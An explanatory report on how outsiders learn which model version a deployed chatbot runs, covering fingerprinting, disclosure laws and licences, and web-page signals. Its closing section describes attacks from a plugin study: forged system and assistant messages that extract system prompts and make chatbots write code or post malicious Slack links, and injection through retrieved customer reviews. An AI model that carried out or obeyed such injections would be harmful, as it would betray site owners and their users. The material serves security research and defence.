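# Model version disclosure in deployed chatbots: what outsiders can learn, how it exposes known weaknesses, and what organisations can do

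## What a model version is and why outsiders look for it

Version disclosure is any public sign, intended or not, of which model or software version an online service runs. For a chatbot, the most important sign is the name of its large language model. This is the program that writes the replies, which a developer has trained on a very large body of text. An organisation may name the model on an about page or in a launch announcement. The name may also appear in the code that a web page sends to every browser, or in the chatbot's own answers.

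Most organisations that run a chatbot rent the model from a developer or download it rather than train their own, and many other organisations run the same one. Researchers, hobbyists and criminals test these shared models, and much of what they find is published. An outsider who knows which model a service runs can therefore start from those findings. How much this helps an attacker is disputed, and the answer differs from one part of a chatbot to another.

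### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A deployed chatbot is the whole service that a visitor talks to, and the model is only one part of it. For example, the city council of Riverton, a fictional city with fictional suppliers, has a public assistant on its website. Residents click on a box in the corner of the site to ask about bin collections, parking permits or planning notices. The assistant can also look up the progress of a permit application for anyone who types in the reference number, but it cannot change any record.

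Suppose a resident asks when the council collects garden waste on her street. She types her question into the chat widget in the corner of the page, a small program that runs in her browser and that the council licensed from a software company. The widget sends the question to the council's web server, the software that delivers the site's pages and receives what visitors send. A filter checks the question for abuse and for personal details such as bank account numbers. In a step called retrieval, the assistant then searches the council's web pages, its leaflets, and a calendar of events to which community groups can post. The assistant combines the question with the most relevant passages and the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which visitors normally do not see. Riverton's system prompt limits the assistant to council business and forbids legal advice.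 The combined text goes to the model, which runs on the developer's computers, not the council's. The model produces a reply, a second filter checks it, and the widget shows it to the resident.

Riverton's model belongs to the Larch family, from the developer Halden. A model family is a line of language models that one developer sells or releases under one name. A model version, which engineers also call a snapshot, is one fixed release within that family, usually identified by a number or a date. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), a study of how to identify a model from its answers, gives the example "gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09". The first part names a model in OpenAI's GPT family, and the date identifies the release. Versions can be very similar. For example, the study distinguishes two versions in Microsoft's Phi-3 family that differ in how much text the model can take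 in at once.

Many suppliers also offer an alias, a general model name that the supplier can point to a newer version without the customer changing anything. Riverton's contract is for "Larch 3", which is an alias, so when Halden releases a better snapshot, the council's assistant starts running on it overnight. The council gets corrections without doing any work, but its staff may not know which version is running. A launch announcement that gave the exact snapshot can also go out of date, so an outsider who looks up that snapshot's weaknesses may be reading about faults that Halden has already fixed.

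Pasquini and colleagues compress the service into one line of notation:

o ∼ s(LLM_v(q))

Here q is the visitor's question, o is the answer, and LLM_v is version v of the model. The operator's setup, s, consists of the system prompt, any retrieval, and the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. The sign ∼ marks that chance, because the same question can produce different answers. The outsider wants to find v from q and o alone, without knowing s. This version of the problem is deliberately hard. Someone curious about Riverton has an easier task because they can also read the launch announcement and the widget's code.

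### Separate versions, separate weaknesses

A known weakness is a documented way in which a model or its surrounding software fails. For ordinary software, the document is often an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Each entry normally lists the affected versions. A weakness can be well known without a CVE entry.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit organisation MITRE still updates, has entries for the model, the system prompt, the retrieved data and the software packages that tie an AI service together. For the code in the page there is OWASP's *Review Webpage Content for Information Leakage*, a chapter in the testing guide of a foundation for web security. Applied to Riverton, with the web server added, they give roughly this picture:

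| Part | What counts as its version | One way in which it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The snapshot behind the alias "Larch 3" on a given day | A visitor finds wording that gets past the model's restrictions (a jailbreak) |
| System prompt | The council's latest edit, which has no public number | The model repeats the instructions to a visitor, along with any password that staff left in them |
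| Filters | The release of the filtering product and the council's settings | Hostile text in another language or an unusual encoding passes the check |
| Connected data | The state of the pages, leaflets and calendar at the last update | Someone plants false or hostile text in the calendar |
| AI software packages | The release number of each package | A package that an attacker has tampered with runs the attacker's code |
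| Chat widget | A release number, sometimes visible in the page's code | An access key sits in code that every browser receives |
| Web server | A release number | The council has not yet patched a published security hole |

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. An attacker can type it into the chat box or, less obviously, hide it in material the assistant will later retrieve, such as a calendar posting about a village fair. The model would then read it while answering a resident's question. Whether the injection works depends partly on the model version. What it can achieve depends on the assistant's permissions, which in Riverton go no further than looking up permit applications.

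The parts are also updated on separate schedules. The council may patch its web server every week and leave the system prompt unchanged for a year. "Which version does it run?" therefore covers seven questions, and learning that the assistant runs on Larch answers only one of them. It doesn't reveal the widget's release number, for example, and a security hole in the web server stays open whichever model the assistant uses.

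### Reconnaissance, passive and active

Reconnaissance is gathering information about a target before deciding whether and how to attack it. Pasquini and colleagues describe it as the first phase of any penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its faults. Their classic example is identifying a remote computer's operating system from small peculiarities in its network traffic.

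Outsiders can try to identify a chatbot's version in two ways. Passive identification means inferring the version from what the organisation has already published or sends to every visitor. Active fingerprinting means sending the chatbot questions and analysing its answers. Pasquini and colleagues report over 95 per cent accuracy with this method across 42 versions. Fingerprinting leaves the questions in the chat records, where staff could in principle notice them, whereas someone who reads Riverton's launch announcement is one visitor among thousands in the council's logs.

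A banner is a label in a service's output that gives the service's name or version. The term comes from network security, where "banner grabbing" means connecting to a service just to read its label. Pasquini and colleagues extend "banner grabbing" to asking a chatbot what model it is. They advise against relying on the reply, since some models name another developer's product.

### How web security came to treat banners as a minor leak

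Web servers also have a banner, and the argument over it is much older than the one over chatbots. The IETF, which maintains the internet's technical standards, defines the banner in the HTTP standard, the rules by which browsers and servers exchange pages. A server may attach to each response a line named "Server", which lists one or more products, each with an optional version number. The standard's example, "CERN/3.0 libwww/2.17", dates from the early web. The line is meant to help engineers trace compatibility problems and to let other programs work around the limits of a particular server.

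Testers also use the server banner to look for weaknesses. OWASP's *Fingerprint Web Server (OTG-INFO-002)*, from an older edition of its testing guide, calls identifying a server a critical task, because the type and version point the tester to known vulnerabilities and the exploits that fit them. The IETF is much less concerned about the danger. It advises against "needlessly fine-grained detail" in the banner because long values slow the response and might make it "(slightly) easier" for attackers to find and exploit known holes. But its security notes nearly withdraw the second reason, saying that in practice attackers tend to try every hole they know of, whatever version the banner shows.

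That is plausible for web servers. An automated tool loses almost nothing by trying an exploit on an immune machine, so checking the version first saves little. The usual practice is to treat the banner as a small fault that is easy to fix. *Alert Tag*, a page from the free web scanner ZAP, rates two response headers that reveal a site's underlying software as "Low" risk. *Security headers*, part of an NHS Wales engineering handbook, says teams should remove such headers, and its bad example is a response that gives the exact versions of Microsoft's web server and application framework.

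OWASP also asks testers to read the comments, metadata and scripts that a site sends to the browser, and to look for source maps, files that turn compressed code back into the readable original. Some of this material is dangerous in itself, such as a password in a comment or an unrestricted access key in a script. OWASP says that certain metadata tags, by contrast, give an attacker no direct means of attack and only help to build a profile of the application. A model name in the code of Riverton's widget is like those tags, because nobody can log in with it.

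Whether the IETF's reasoning carries over to chatbots depends on how easily an attacker can try everything. Generic jailbreak texts circulate freely, and an attacker can paste in one after another without knowing the model. But Pasquini and colleagues argue that inputs tailored to a specific version succeed considerably more often, and that an attacker who knows the version can tailor them without touching the target. If anyone can download the model, the attacker can refine the input on a private copy. If not, the attacker can practise on the developer's own paid service, avoiding the target's limits on the number of questions and the risk that its staff notice. To support the argument, they identified a model and then optimised a prompt injection for it, in a simulated environment rather than against a live service. This demonstration shows that a version can be more useful to a chatbot's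 attacker than a banner is to a web server's, but not that criminals work this way.

### Where MITRE files the technique

ATLAS lists the practice as "Discover AI Model Family" (AML.T0014). In the July 2026 release, MITRE defines it as discovering "the general family of a model". An adversary may find general information about the model in documentation, which corresponds to passive identification, or categorise the model by analysing its responses to "carefully constructed examples", which corresponds to active fingerprinting. MITRE adds that knowing the family can help an adversary find a means of attack and tailor it.

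MITRE groups its techniques under tactics, the aims that an attacker pursues at successive stages. It places this technique under Discovery rather than Reconnaissance, which is a little surprising. Reconnaissance, the first of the sixteen tactics, covers information that an attacker gathers, actively or passively, to plan later operations. Discovery is the tenth, and MITRE describes it largely in terms of an intruder who already has a foothold and is looking around. An attacker needs no foothold with a public chatbot, because any visitor can read the about page or type a question. MITRE does place the neighbouring steps under Reconnaissance: searching the victim's own websites, actively scanning its systems, and searching published work on the vulnerabilities of a class of models. A defender who looks only at the Reconnaissance column of ATLAS will therefore miss the entry that fits best.

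The entry is also coarse, because it still refers to the model family when an attacker would often want the version. MITRE first wrote it in May 2021, before most of the public had used a chatbot. Its maturity label is "Feasible", the weakest of the three that appear in the catalogue, while active scanning has the strongest, "Realized".

### Who wants to know

Criminals want to know the model version for the reasons Pasquini and colleagues set out, and they want the current one because a weakness in a retired snapshot is of no use to them. Security testers want the same information and get it in much the same way, but with permission. Pasquini and colleagues released their tool publicly and insist that anyone who uses it first get the explicit consent of the application's owner.

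Other people want to know the version for reasons that have nothing to do with breaking in. If Riverton's assistant gives a resident the wrong deadline for appealing against a parking fine, a journalist may want to find out whether the fault lies in the model or in an old council leaflet. To do so, the journalist would need to put the question to the same version, which may no longer be the one behind the alias. A regulator who takes up the resident's complaint would need to do the same, and may also need to know which company's computers handled her details. A neighbouring council thinking of buying the same assistant wants to know whether published test results for Larch apply to the product on offer. A competitor of Riverton's supplier, preparing a rival bid, can estimate running costs from the family name alone.

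The journalist and the regulator need to know exactly which version was in use on a past date, and only a record kept by the council or its supplier can reliably show that. The criminal needs to know which version is in use now, and can try to work it out from outside.

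## What organisations say about their chatbot's model, and the rules that make them say it

An outsider who wants to know which model a chatbot runs on can start with what the operator and its suppliers have published. Press offices publish these details to get coverage, privacy officers because they have to explain where personal data goes, and suppliers to show that a government is their customer. Some documents name only the supplier and others give the exact model snapshot, sometimes for the same service.

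### The public documents about one chatbot

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot in the British government's mobile app, answers questions from official guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced its release on 14 May 2026 in *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that month, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026).

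*About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the page for users, says that the tool uses the same large language model as Claude, the chatbot made by the American developer Anthropic. This identifies the supplier and the model family but not the version, and Anthropic sells many models under the name Claude. The dates in *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's list of when each model retires, imply that nine of them were in general service on its own platforms on the day of the launch.

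The engineers were no more exact about the version. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), published a day after the launch post, mentions "Anthropic models" and Amazon's Titan, a model that turns text into numbers so that the search step can compare meanings. In the trade press, National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* was misleadingly specific. It says the service runs on Anthropic's "flagship Claude model", which readers who know the product range would take to mean Opus, then the most expensive standard Claude model.

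Yet anyone could look up an exact version, because the department, DSIT, had published it on 7 October 2025 in a government register of algorithmic tools. The record has one field for the model's name and another for its version, and both contain the identifier that the chatbot's software sends when it requests an answer:

`eu.anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-20250514-v1:0`

The model is Claude Sonnet 4, from the middle of Anthropic's range, and the snapshot is dated 14 May 2025. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, hosts the model for GDS on a rental service called Bedrock. AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4* gives the launch date as 23 May 2025, nine days after the snapshot date. The prefix "eu" means that AWS may process a question in any of several European data centres, regardless of which one GDS sent it to. The record also names the database, the search software and the web framework, but doesn't give their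 version numbers.

Other kinds of document rarely identify anything more specific than the supplier. European and British data protection law lets an organisation list the categories of recipients of personal data instead of naming them, so a privacy notice can lawfully leave out the AI company's name. A subprocessor list, on which a software company names the other firms that handle its customers' data, is usually more informative. If the company behind Riverton's chat widget put Halden on such a list, an outsider would have a likely supplier for every council that uses the widget, but wouldn't know which of those councils had switched the AI features on.

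Procurement records name the supplier because it is a party to the contract. In its record, DSIT lists the procurement route as the "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle" and states that Anthropic provided engineering support. The contract also came up in Parliament in October 2025, in a question that mentions Claude, Anthropic and GOV.UK Chat together (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government*, 2025).

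Suppliers' publicity is easy to misread. In January 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the British government. *UK Government Partners with Anthropic to Launch AI-Powered Assistant* (Roche, 2026) reported it as a plan to develop and pilot a Claude-based assistant. GDS had by then been testing GOV.UK Chat for years. Readers who assume the two assistants are the same product may attribute the model behind one to the other.

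### Narrowing the candidates by date

When the public documents give only a family, dates can do some of the remaining work. Suppose Riverton council published its launch post in March 2026, and the only useful line in it is that the new assistant "runs on Larch, from Halden". Halden, like most suppliers, has a public page with the release and retirement date of every version. An outsider can set the two side by side:

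| Larch version | Released | Retired | Possible in March 2026? | Possible in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch 2 | February 2024 | March 2025 | No | No |
| Larch 2.5 | September 2024 | January 2026 | No | No |
| Larch 3, first snapshot | June 2025 | September 2026 | Yes | No |
| Larch 3, second snapshot | November 2025 | Still available | Yes | Yes |
| Larch 3 Mini | December 2025 | Still available | Yes | Yes |
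| Larch 3, third snapshot | May 2026 | Still available | No | Yes |
| Larch 4 | September 2026 | Still available | No | Yes |

When the council launched its chatbot, Halden had already withdrawn Larch 2 and Larch 2.5, and two other versions did not exist yet. The outsider can therefore narrow the seven versions to three without sending the chatbot a message.

But those are the candidates for launch day, and the assistant may run on a different model by the time someone reads the post in December. By then, the first snapshot of Larch 3 is no longer available and two newer versions are possible. In fact, the alias in the council's contract pointed to the second snapshot in March and to the third from May, so all three candidates on the March list are wrong by December.

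### Where the dates mislead

Anyone relying on a retirement date should first check which company set it, because several companies may host the same snapshot and each decides when to drop it. Claude Sonnet 4 had at least four end dates in 2026. GitHub (2026) set 6 May for its coding assistant, Copilot. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* lists 19 May for some of the data company's products. Anthropic retired the model from its own platforms on 15 June, and AWS kept it on Bedrock until 14 October.

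Only the AWS date matters for GOV.UK Chat, because DSIT's record lists the model as running on Bedrock. An outsider who relied on Anthropic's table would have ruled out the recorded version four months too early. From 14 October, AWS rejects any request for that model, so the version in the 2025 record can no longer be the live one. GDS must have replaced it by then if the chatbot was to keep working, but the dates don't show when it did so or what it chose instead.

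Suppliers' retirement notices usually recommend a replacement, but a customer may have switched to a different model. Anthropic's page now recommends Sonnet 5.5 to former users of Sonnet 4. Judging by the page's own dates, Sonnet 5.5 seems to have come out in late September 2026, more than three months after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, so Anthropic evidently updates old recommendations as new models arrive. GitHub's notice from the spring recommended Sonnet 4.6, which is a better guide to what customers could have chosen at the time, but still only a guess about any one of them.

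Operators also leave old pages up. DSIT's record of October 2025 describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. The Government Digital Service (GDS) privacy notice of the same date, *GOV.UK Chat*, describes a feature for test users with iPhones. By May 2026, GDS was opening the service to everyone with the app. The wider release doesn't mean the model changed, but GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (March 2026) explains that the team built the system to take new models as they became available.

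An organisation can also upgrade late. AWS's policy for models of that period, according to its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, was to keep each one available for at least twelve months, and Sonnet 4 stayed available for almost seventeen. A customer with a working service and a long approval process has little reason to switch early, so the newest version on the supplier's list is not necessarily the one it is most likely to be using.

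One problem with model names is that a single product name can cover several snapshots. In the public summary of its record for Ask Ops, a prototype chatbot that answered civil servants' questions about personnel rules, DSIT gives the model as Claude Sonnet 3.5. Anthropic's table lists two snapshots under that name, from June and October 2024. Anthropic retired both on the same day in October 2025, so their retirement dates can't be used to tell them apart.

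An undated name is also ambiguous, because it can refer to one fixed release or to whatever is current. Riverton's "Larch 3" has no date because it is an alias. Anthropic has also accepted an undated identifier for Sonnet 4.5, but describes it as another name for the same model. Since February 2026, the identifiers in Anthropic's table have had no dates. An outsider who finds an undated name therefore has to read the supplier's documentation to learn what it refers to.

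Finally, a chatbot may use more than one model. Many services use routing, in which software chooses a model for each question. If Riverton's supplier sent short questions about bin days to Larch 3 Mini and the rest to Larch 3, two residents could get answers from different models within the same minute. According to DSIT's record, GOV.UK Chat used Sonnet 4 to sort questions, write answers and check them, but another operator might use a different model for each job. Copilot's users can choose a model from a menu. A public statement that names one model may therefore be true of only part of the service.

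Date inference is therefore useful for ruling out versions but unreliable for confirming one. It works best when the statement is recent, the host is known and the supplier releases new versions infrequently.

### What the law requires

Most of the statements so far were voluntary. DSIT's record was not, and a few other rules also oblige organisations to publish something about their AI. They differ in how far down they go, from the bare use of AI to the exact version:

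| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and users of certain AI systems | The use of AI |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large providers of image, video and audio generators | The provider, and the system's name and version |
| China's display rule | Public generative AI apps in mainland China | The filed model's name and number, in practice close to the family |
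| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government | The exact version, unless an exemption applies |
| US federal AI inventories | Most federal agencies | The use of AI, with further details set by yearly instructions |

**The European Union.** Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers to design chatbots and other systems that interact with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. None of the article's other duties concerns the model's identity. Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a law-firm review of Chinese AI regulation, compares this duty with similar rules elsewhere. Organisations that use emotion recognition or sort people by biometric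 data must tell those people. Organisations must also label deepfakes and, with exceptions, AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

A council in the EU could meet the AI Act's duty to tell people they are using a chatbot with one line above the chat box, "You are talking to an AI assistant", without naming a supplier. Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build products on those models, but gives the public no right to that documentation.

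California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, comes closer to a version rule than Article 50 does. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users or visitors to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce. The Act lists the provider's name and the system's name and version number among the disclosure's contents. The requirement doesn't cover text, so it doesn't help identify the model behind an ordinary chatbot. The version number also belongs to the system rather than the model, and a company can number its system however it likes.

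China has the broadest rule for naming the model of a public chatbot. It appears in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of newly approved services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). An app that is already online should show, in a prominent place or on its product page, which filed or registered AI service it uses, with the model's name and its filing or launch number.

In China, a company that offers its own model to the public files it with the national regulator, while a company whose app only calls a filed model registers the app with the local office. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for local firms, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, limits registration to public services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The underlying regulation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), does not apply to organisations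 that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company's internal help desk is exempt.

By 31 October 2026 the regulator had counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗*, a legal analysis of how officials enforce the rules, gives an April total of 530 registered apps, which implies growth of 80 per cent in six months. That April, officials began an enforcement campaign that made failure to file or register a priority. According to the same analysis, a company that adds a system prompt to a filed model or connects it to a document store usually doesn't need a filing of its own. Substantial retraining may require one, but no published rule sets a threshold. A company can therefore display a model's name without disclosing some of the changes it has made to the model.

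A Chinese operator that follows the rule discloses the model's supplier and family, but an outsider has to find the version by other means. Some filing numbers became public in October 2026, when Chinese users noticed them in the official approval records for iPhones. etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, lists three, among them "ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901". This number seems to consist of a province, the name of Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen family and a date in September 2023. Alibaba has released many versions since then, so the number does not identify a specific one. The date is also an unreliable clue, because the number for Apple's own service contains a date in June 2025, though etnet reports that Apple completed the filing in July 2026.

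**The United Kingdom.** DSIT published its GOV.UK Chat record under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), or ATRS, a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. The template has separate fields for the model's name and version. In the guidance's example, an imaginary school admissions tool, these are "Y-Admissions" and "v4.1". Of the public-sector rules covered here, only the ATRS clearly calls for the exact version.

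The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and other central bodies that deal with the public, to publish a record for certain tools. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them, from the pilot stage onwards. The policy lists a public chatbot on a government website as an example of a tool that is covered, and a similar chatbot for a department's staff as one that is not. Local government is not bound by the policy, so if Riverton were British it could decline to publish anything, although the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* recommends the template to the wider public sector.

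A department that is reluctant to publish a model version has to apply a test borrowed from freedom of information law. It imagines that someone has requested the full record, and may leave out of the published record whatever it could lawfully withhold from that person. Under the policy, a vaguer entry is better than an empty field, and an empty field is better than no record. So a department with a good reason could write "a commercially available language model" where DSIT wrote the full identifier, or mark the field exempt and explain why. It should publish nothing only when it could not even confirm that the tool exists.

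Commercial secrecy is a weak ground for an exemption. The policy says that suppliers selling to public bodies "should be comfortable with this level of transparency", and that departments should make this clear when they invite bids. The guidance is more cautious about security, and advises teams to consider which technical details would create an unnecessary risk. But it also calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence", and says that if the information in a record endangers a tool, the tool probably has faults that need fixing anyway.

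US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI use cases, currently under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to compile an inventory at least once a year and post a public version, with exceptions for the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Each entry covers a use case, such as answering the public's questions about benefits, which may involve several models or change models between editions. The memorandum itself does not require agencies to give a model's name or version, and it leaves the details of each entry to separate instructions. An agency may still name a commercial product, which lets outsiders look up the supplier, but a yearly list does not reliably show which model version is running today.

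### What licences require

Some developers require organisations that use their models to name them. These requirements mainly apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because developers publish them under licences that can include such conditions.

Meta's Llama models have the best-known condition. Under the Llama 3.1 licence of July 2024 and its successors, anyone who offers a product or service that contains Llama must prominently display the words "Built with Llama". The notice can go on a related website, in the user interface, in a blog post, on an about page or in the product's documentation, so an outsider may have to check all five. This requirement applies to providers of any size. The licence's threshold of 700 million monthly users only determines who must ask Meta for a separate licence.

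"Built with Llama" identifies the model family but not the version. The original Llama 3 licence, from April 2024, required the words "Built with Meta Llama 3", but Meta dropped the number three months later. A company that uses Llama to train or improve another model, and then distributes that model, must also begin the new model's name with "Llama". This can reveal that a separately branded model was derived from Llama, but not from which version.

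The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, a short, permissive licence common in open-source software, with one added condition. A commercial product or service that uses the model, or anything derived from it, must prominently display "Kimi K2" in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than 20 million US dollars in monthly revenue. As the clause is worded, both thresholds apply to the product or service, so a large company could use the model in a small product without showing the name.

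The licence for Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, keeps the two thresholds and changes the required words to "Kimi K2.5". This wording is more useful to an outsider than Meta's notice because it gives the generation as well as the family, but it still doesn't give the exact version. For example, Moonshot released an updated K2 in September 2025 under the same general name, so a notice reading "Kimi K2" would fit both releases.

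Few chatbots will reach those thresholds. Riverton's assistant would not, because it earns nothing and serves one city. A product that does reach them can still launch without the notice, and the public may then learn about the model some other way, as happened with the coding tool Cursor in 2026.

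## What the page source and network traffic reveal

The name of Cursor's model became public because a developer read the messages that the company's software was sending over the network. A public chatbot's web page exchanges similar messages with a server, and it delivers a lot of readable code before the visitor types anything. Reading this material is a form of passive identification. An outsider only has to ask one ordinary question, such as when the council collects garden waste, to see the messages as well as the code.

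### What a browser receives

When a resident opens Riverton council's home page, her browser requests it from the council's web server and receives a text file in HTML, the markup language of web pages. The markup contains the headings and paragraphs she sees and the addresses of other files the browser has to fetch. One of these files is the chat widget's script, which comes from the widget company's servers. The script draws the chat box and sends off what she types. The markup may also contain comments, which are developers' notes that the browser ignores, and a block of settings for the widget, such as its colour and greeting.

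She then types her question. The browser sends the server a request containing the question and, usually, a number that identifies the conversation. The server's reply normally consists of labelled fields, and the widget may display only the one that holds the text of the answer. Other fields might hold the length of the answer, the leaflets that the search step found, or the name of the model.

Any visitor can read all of this, because a browser can't run a script or display a page that it hasn't received. Developers can compress a script so that it is tedious to read, but they can't withhold it. Encryption protects the traffic from eavesdroppers between the browser and the server, but not from the visitor, whose own computer has to decrypt it. The major browsers include developer tools that list every file and message. Users of a phone or desktop app can often get the same view with a proxy,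 a program that relays the app's traffic and shows it to them, although some apps won't work through one.

### What each signal identifies

| Signal | What it can identify | Why it is there | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address of the chat script | The chat vendor | The widget can't load without it | High, though the site may have switched the chatbot off |
| Release numbers in file names and response headers | The exact release of the widget or web framework | Build tools add them, partly so that browsers fetch the new file after an update | High if a tool writes the number, though some suppliers fix holes without changing it |
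| Comments and source maps | The framework, sometimes the model supplier | Developers forget to remove them before launch | Low for anything current, because nobody updates an old comment |
| Settings in the page | Active features, sometimes a model name | Sending the whole block is less work than picking out what the widget needs | Moderate, because the server may ignore them |
| Destination of each request | The company that receives the question | The browser has to send the question somewhere | Very high for that company, but it says nothing about companies further back |
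| Extra fields in the reply | The model supplier, sometimes the exact version | The operator's server forwards the supplier's reply unedited | Usually the best evidence about the model, though an operator can change the name |
| Error messages | The model supplier, sometimes the fact that it has retired the model | The supplier's error text helps developers with repairs | Good for the supplier at the time of the error |

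The most reliable signals are the ones the chatbot needs to work. If the address of Riverton's widget script were wrong, the chat box would not appear. A model name in the settings is only a label, so it could be left over from a trial two years ago without anyone noticing.

A model name in the reply is better evidence, because the supplier's software normally generates it with each answer. Suppose Halden's replies name the exact snapshot that produced the text, and the council's server passes them on in full. Anyone who looked in April and again in June would see that the alias "Larch 3" had moved from the second snapshot to the third, which launch posts and release dates can't show.

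The format of a reply is weaker evidence of its source than a name in it, because suppliers copy each other's formats. Inworld's *Accounts/fireworks/models/kimi K2p5*, a sales page from a company that resells access to many developers' models, offers the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 through software written for OpenAI's service. The company also offers automatic switching between suppliers. A reply in OpenAI's format may therefore come from another developer's model.

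### Finding chatbots by their software

Page source usually reveals more exact information about the software around a model than about the model itself, because the visitor's browser has to download the chat widget's code, often with a release number, but never downloads the model.

The best evidence comes from *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study of 17 chatbot plugins, which are packages that let website owners add a chatbot without writing one. Ten are commercial products that work on any site. The other seven work only with WordPress, the most widely used software for managing websites. The researchers chose these seven from 116 search results in the WordPress plugin marketplace, excluding, for example, plugins with fewer than 50 installations and those that couldn't be customised with a site's own data.

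The researchers identified distinctive markup that each plugin leaves in a page. They looked for these markers in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so they didn't have to visit millions of sites. The August 2024 archive covers 38.3 million registered domains, and 10,417 of them contained a marker. By April 2025 the total was 17,474. Most of the sites belong to small organisations, but some belong to local governments, universities and international airports.

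A marker shows that someone installed a plugin, but the site may not be running a chatbot. In September 2024, Kaya and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 of the sites. Of these, 195 were still online and 180 still had a marker. Of those 180, 162 (90%) displayed a chatbot and 125 (69%) had one that answered.

Some of the broken chatbots revealed more than the working ones. Of the 37 that appeared but didn't answer, 30 used plugins that connect the website's own server to the model supplier. In 13 cases the chatbot failed because the site had used up its OpenAI quota, which identifies the supplier. In two others the supplier had withdrawn the model. An outsider could compare this with the supplier's retirement dates to help identify the model, although a chatbot that no longer works is not much of a target.

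The researchers had far less success identifying the models. They asked live chatbots when their training data ended, but many of the answers reflected dates in the site's documents or the developer's instructions. They gave up and tested a range of common models instead. The plugin sometimes narrows the choice of supplier, since all 17 work with OpenAI's models and some work only with those, but the site could still be using any OpenAI model the plugin offers.

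### Flaws that come with the plugin

All sites that run the same release of a plugin share that release's flaws, so identifying the plugin can be more useful to an attacker than identifying the model. The most serious flaw Kaya and colleagues found was in eight plugins, which about 8,000 of the sites used.

A model doesn't remember earlier messages, so the software has to send them again with each new question. Each message has a label for its sender: "system" for the operator, "assistant" for the model, "user" for the visitor, and "tool" for material from other software. Suppliers train their models to give the operator's messages the most weight, which is one of the main defences against prompt injection. The eight plugins kept the conversation history in the visitor's browser and accepted whatever came back without checking it. A visitor could therefore add fake messages labelled as the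 model's and, in seven of the plugins, as the operator's.

To measure the effect on live sites, the researchers tried to obtain the system prompts of 300 chatbots that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the prompt worked in 1 per cent of cases, a forged system message in 56 per cent and a forged assistant message in 55 per cent. Using one forgery or the other, they got 219 prompts. They put their contact details in every request, offered site owners ways to opt out, and reported the flaw to the plugin's developer. Of the prompts, 76 per cent were small variations on standard templates, so most were not very secret.

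The researchers ran the more harmful tests on a simulated sales assistant for a water bottle maker, using 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and repeating each test ten times. One test tried to make the assistant write code, which would let an outsider use the chatbot at the owner's expense. When the system prompt forbade unrelated tasks, the request never succeeded if sent as an ordinary visitor's message, but it succeeded in 38 per cent of runs if sent as a forged assistant message. It succeeded in 62 per cent if sent as a forged system message, which only the five OpenAI models accepted mid-conversation.

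Another test tried to make the assistant post a malicious link to a company's staff through the messaging service Slack, and the results varied widely by model. With the three Google Gemini models tested, the attack worked in all 90 runs even when sent as an ordinary visitor's message. With Claude Sonnet 4, it failed in all 30 runs as a visitor's message but succeeded in all 30 as a forged assistant message. An attacker who knew only that a site used Sonnet 4 would have expected the attack to fail, but it would have worked on any site with the flawed plugin. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

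A second flaw affects the text that a chatbot retrieves. Fifteen plugins can copy a website's pages into the chatbot's store of documents, and none of them separates the owner's text from what strangers have posted. The researchers examined 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin, and 36 displayed customer reviews. When they asked the chatbots about existing reviews, without planting any of their own, 13 answered with details from the reviews. A hostile review could have reached the model in the same way. Seven plugins increase the risk by labelling retrieved text as the operator's.

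Several plugins also sent browsers material that should have stayed on a server:

- Four included the owner's system prompt in plain text.
- One, on more than 130 sites, included the owner's OpenAI access key, which anyone could have used to run up charges.
- The most popular plugin listed each chatbot's active tools in the markup, and its traffic included the raw results that those tools returned.

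The researchers used that list of tools to survey chatbots' capabilities without sending any messages. In April 2025 they found 144 chatbots with active tools. Web search was the most common, on 43 chatbots, and 42 had tools that the site's own developers had written, for example to track orders. An outsider can better judge what a successful injection could achieve from such a list than from a model's name.

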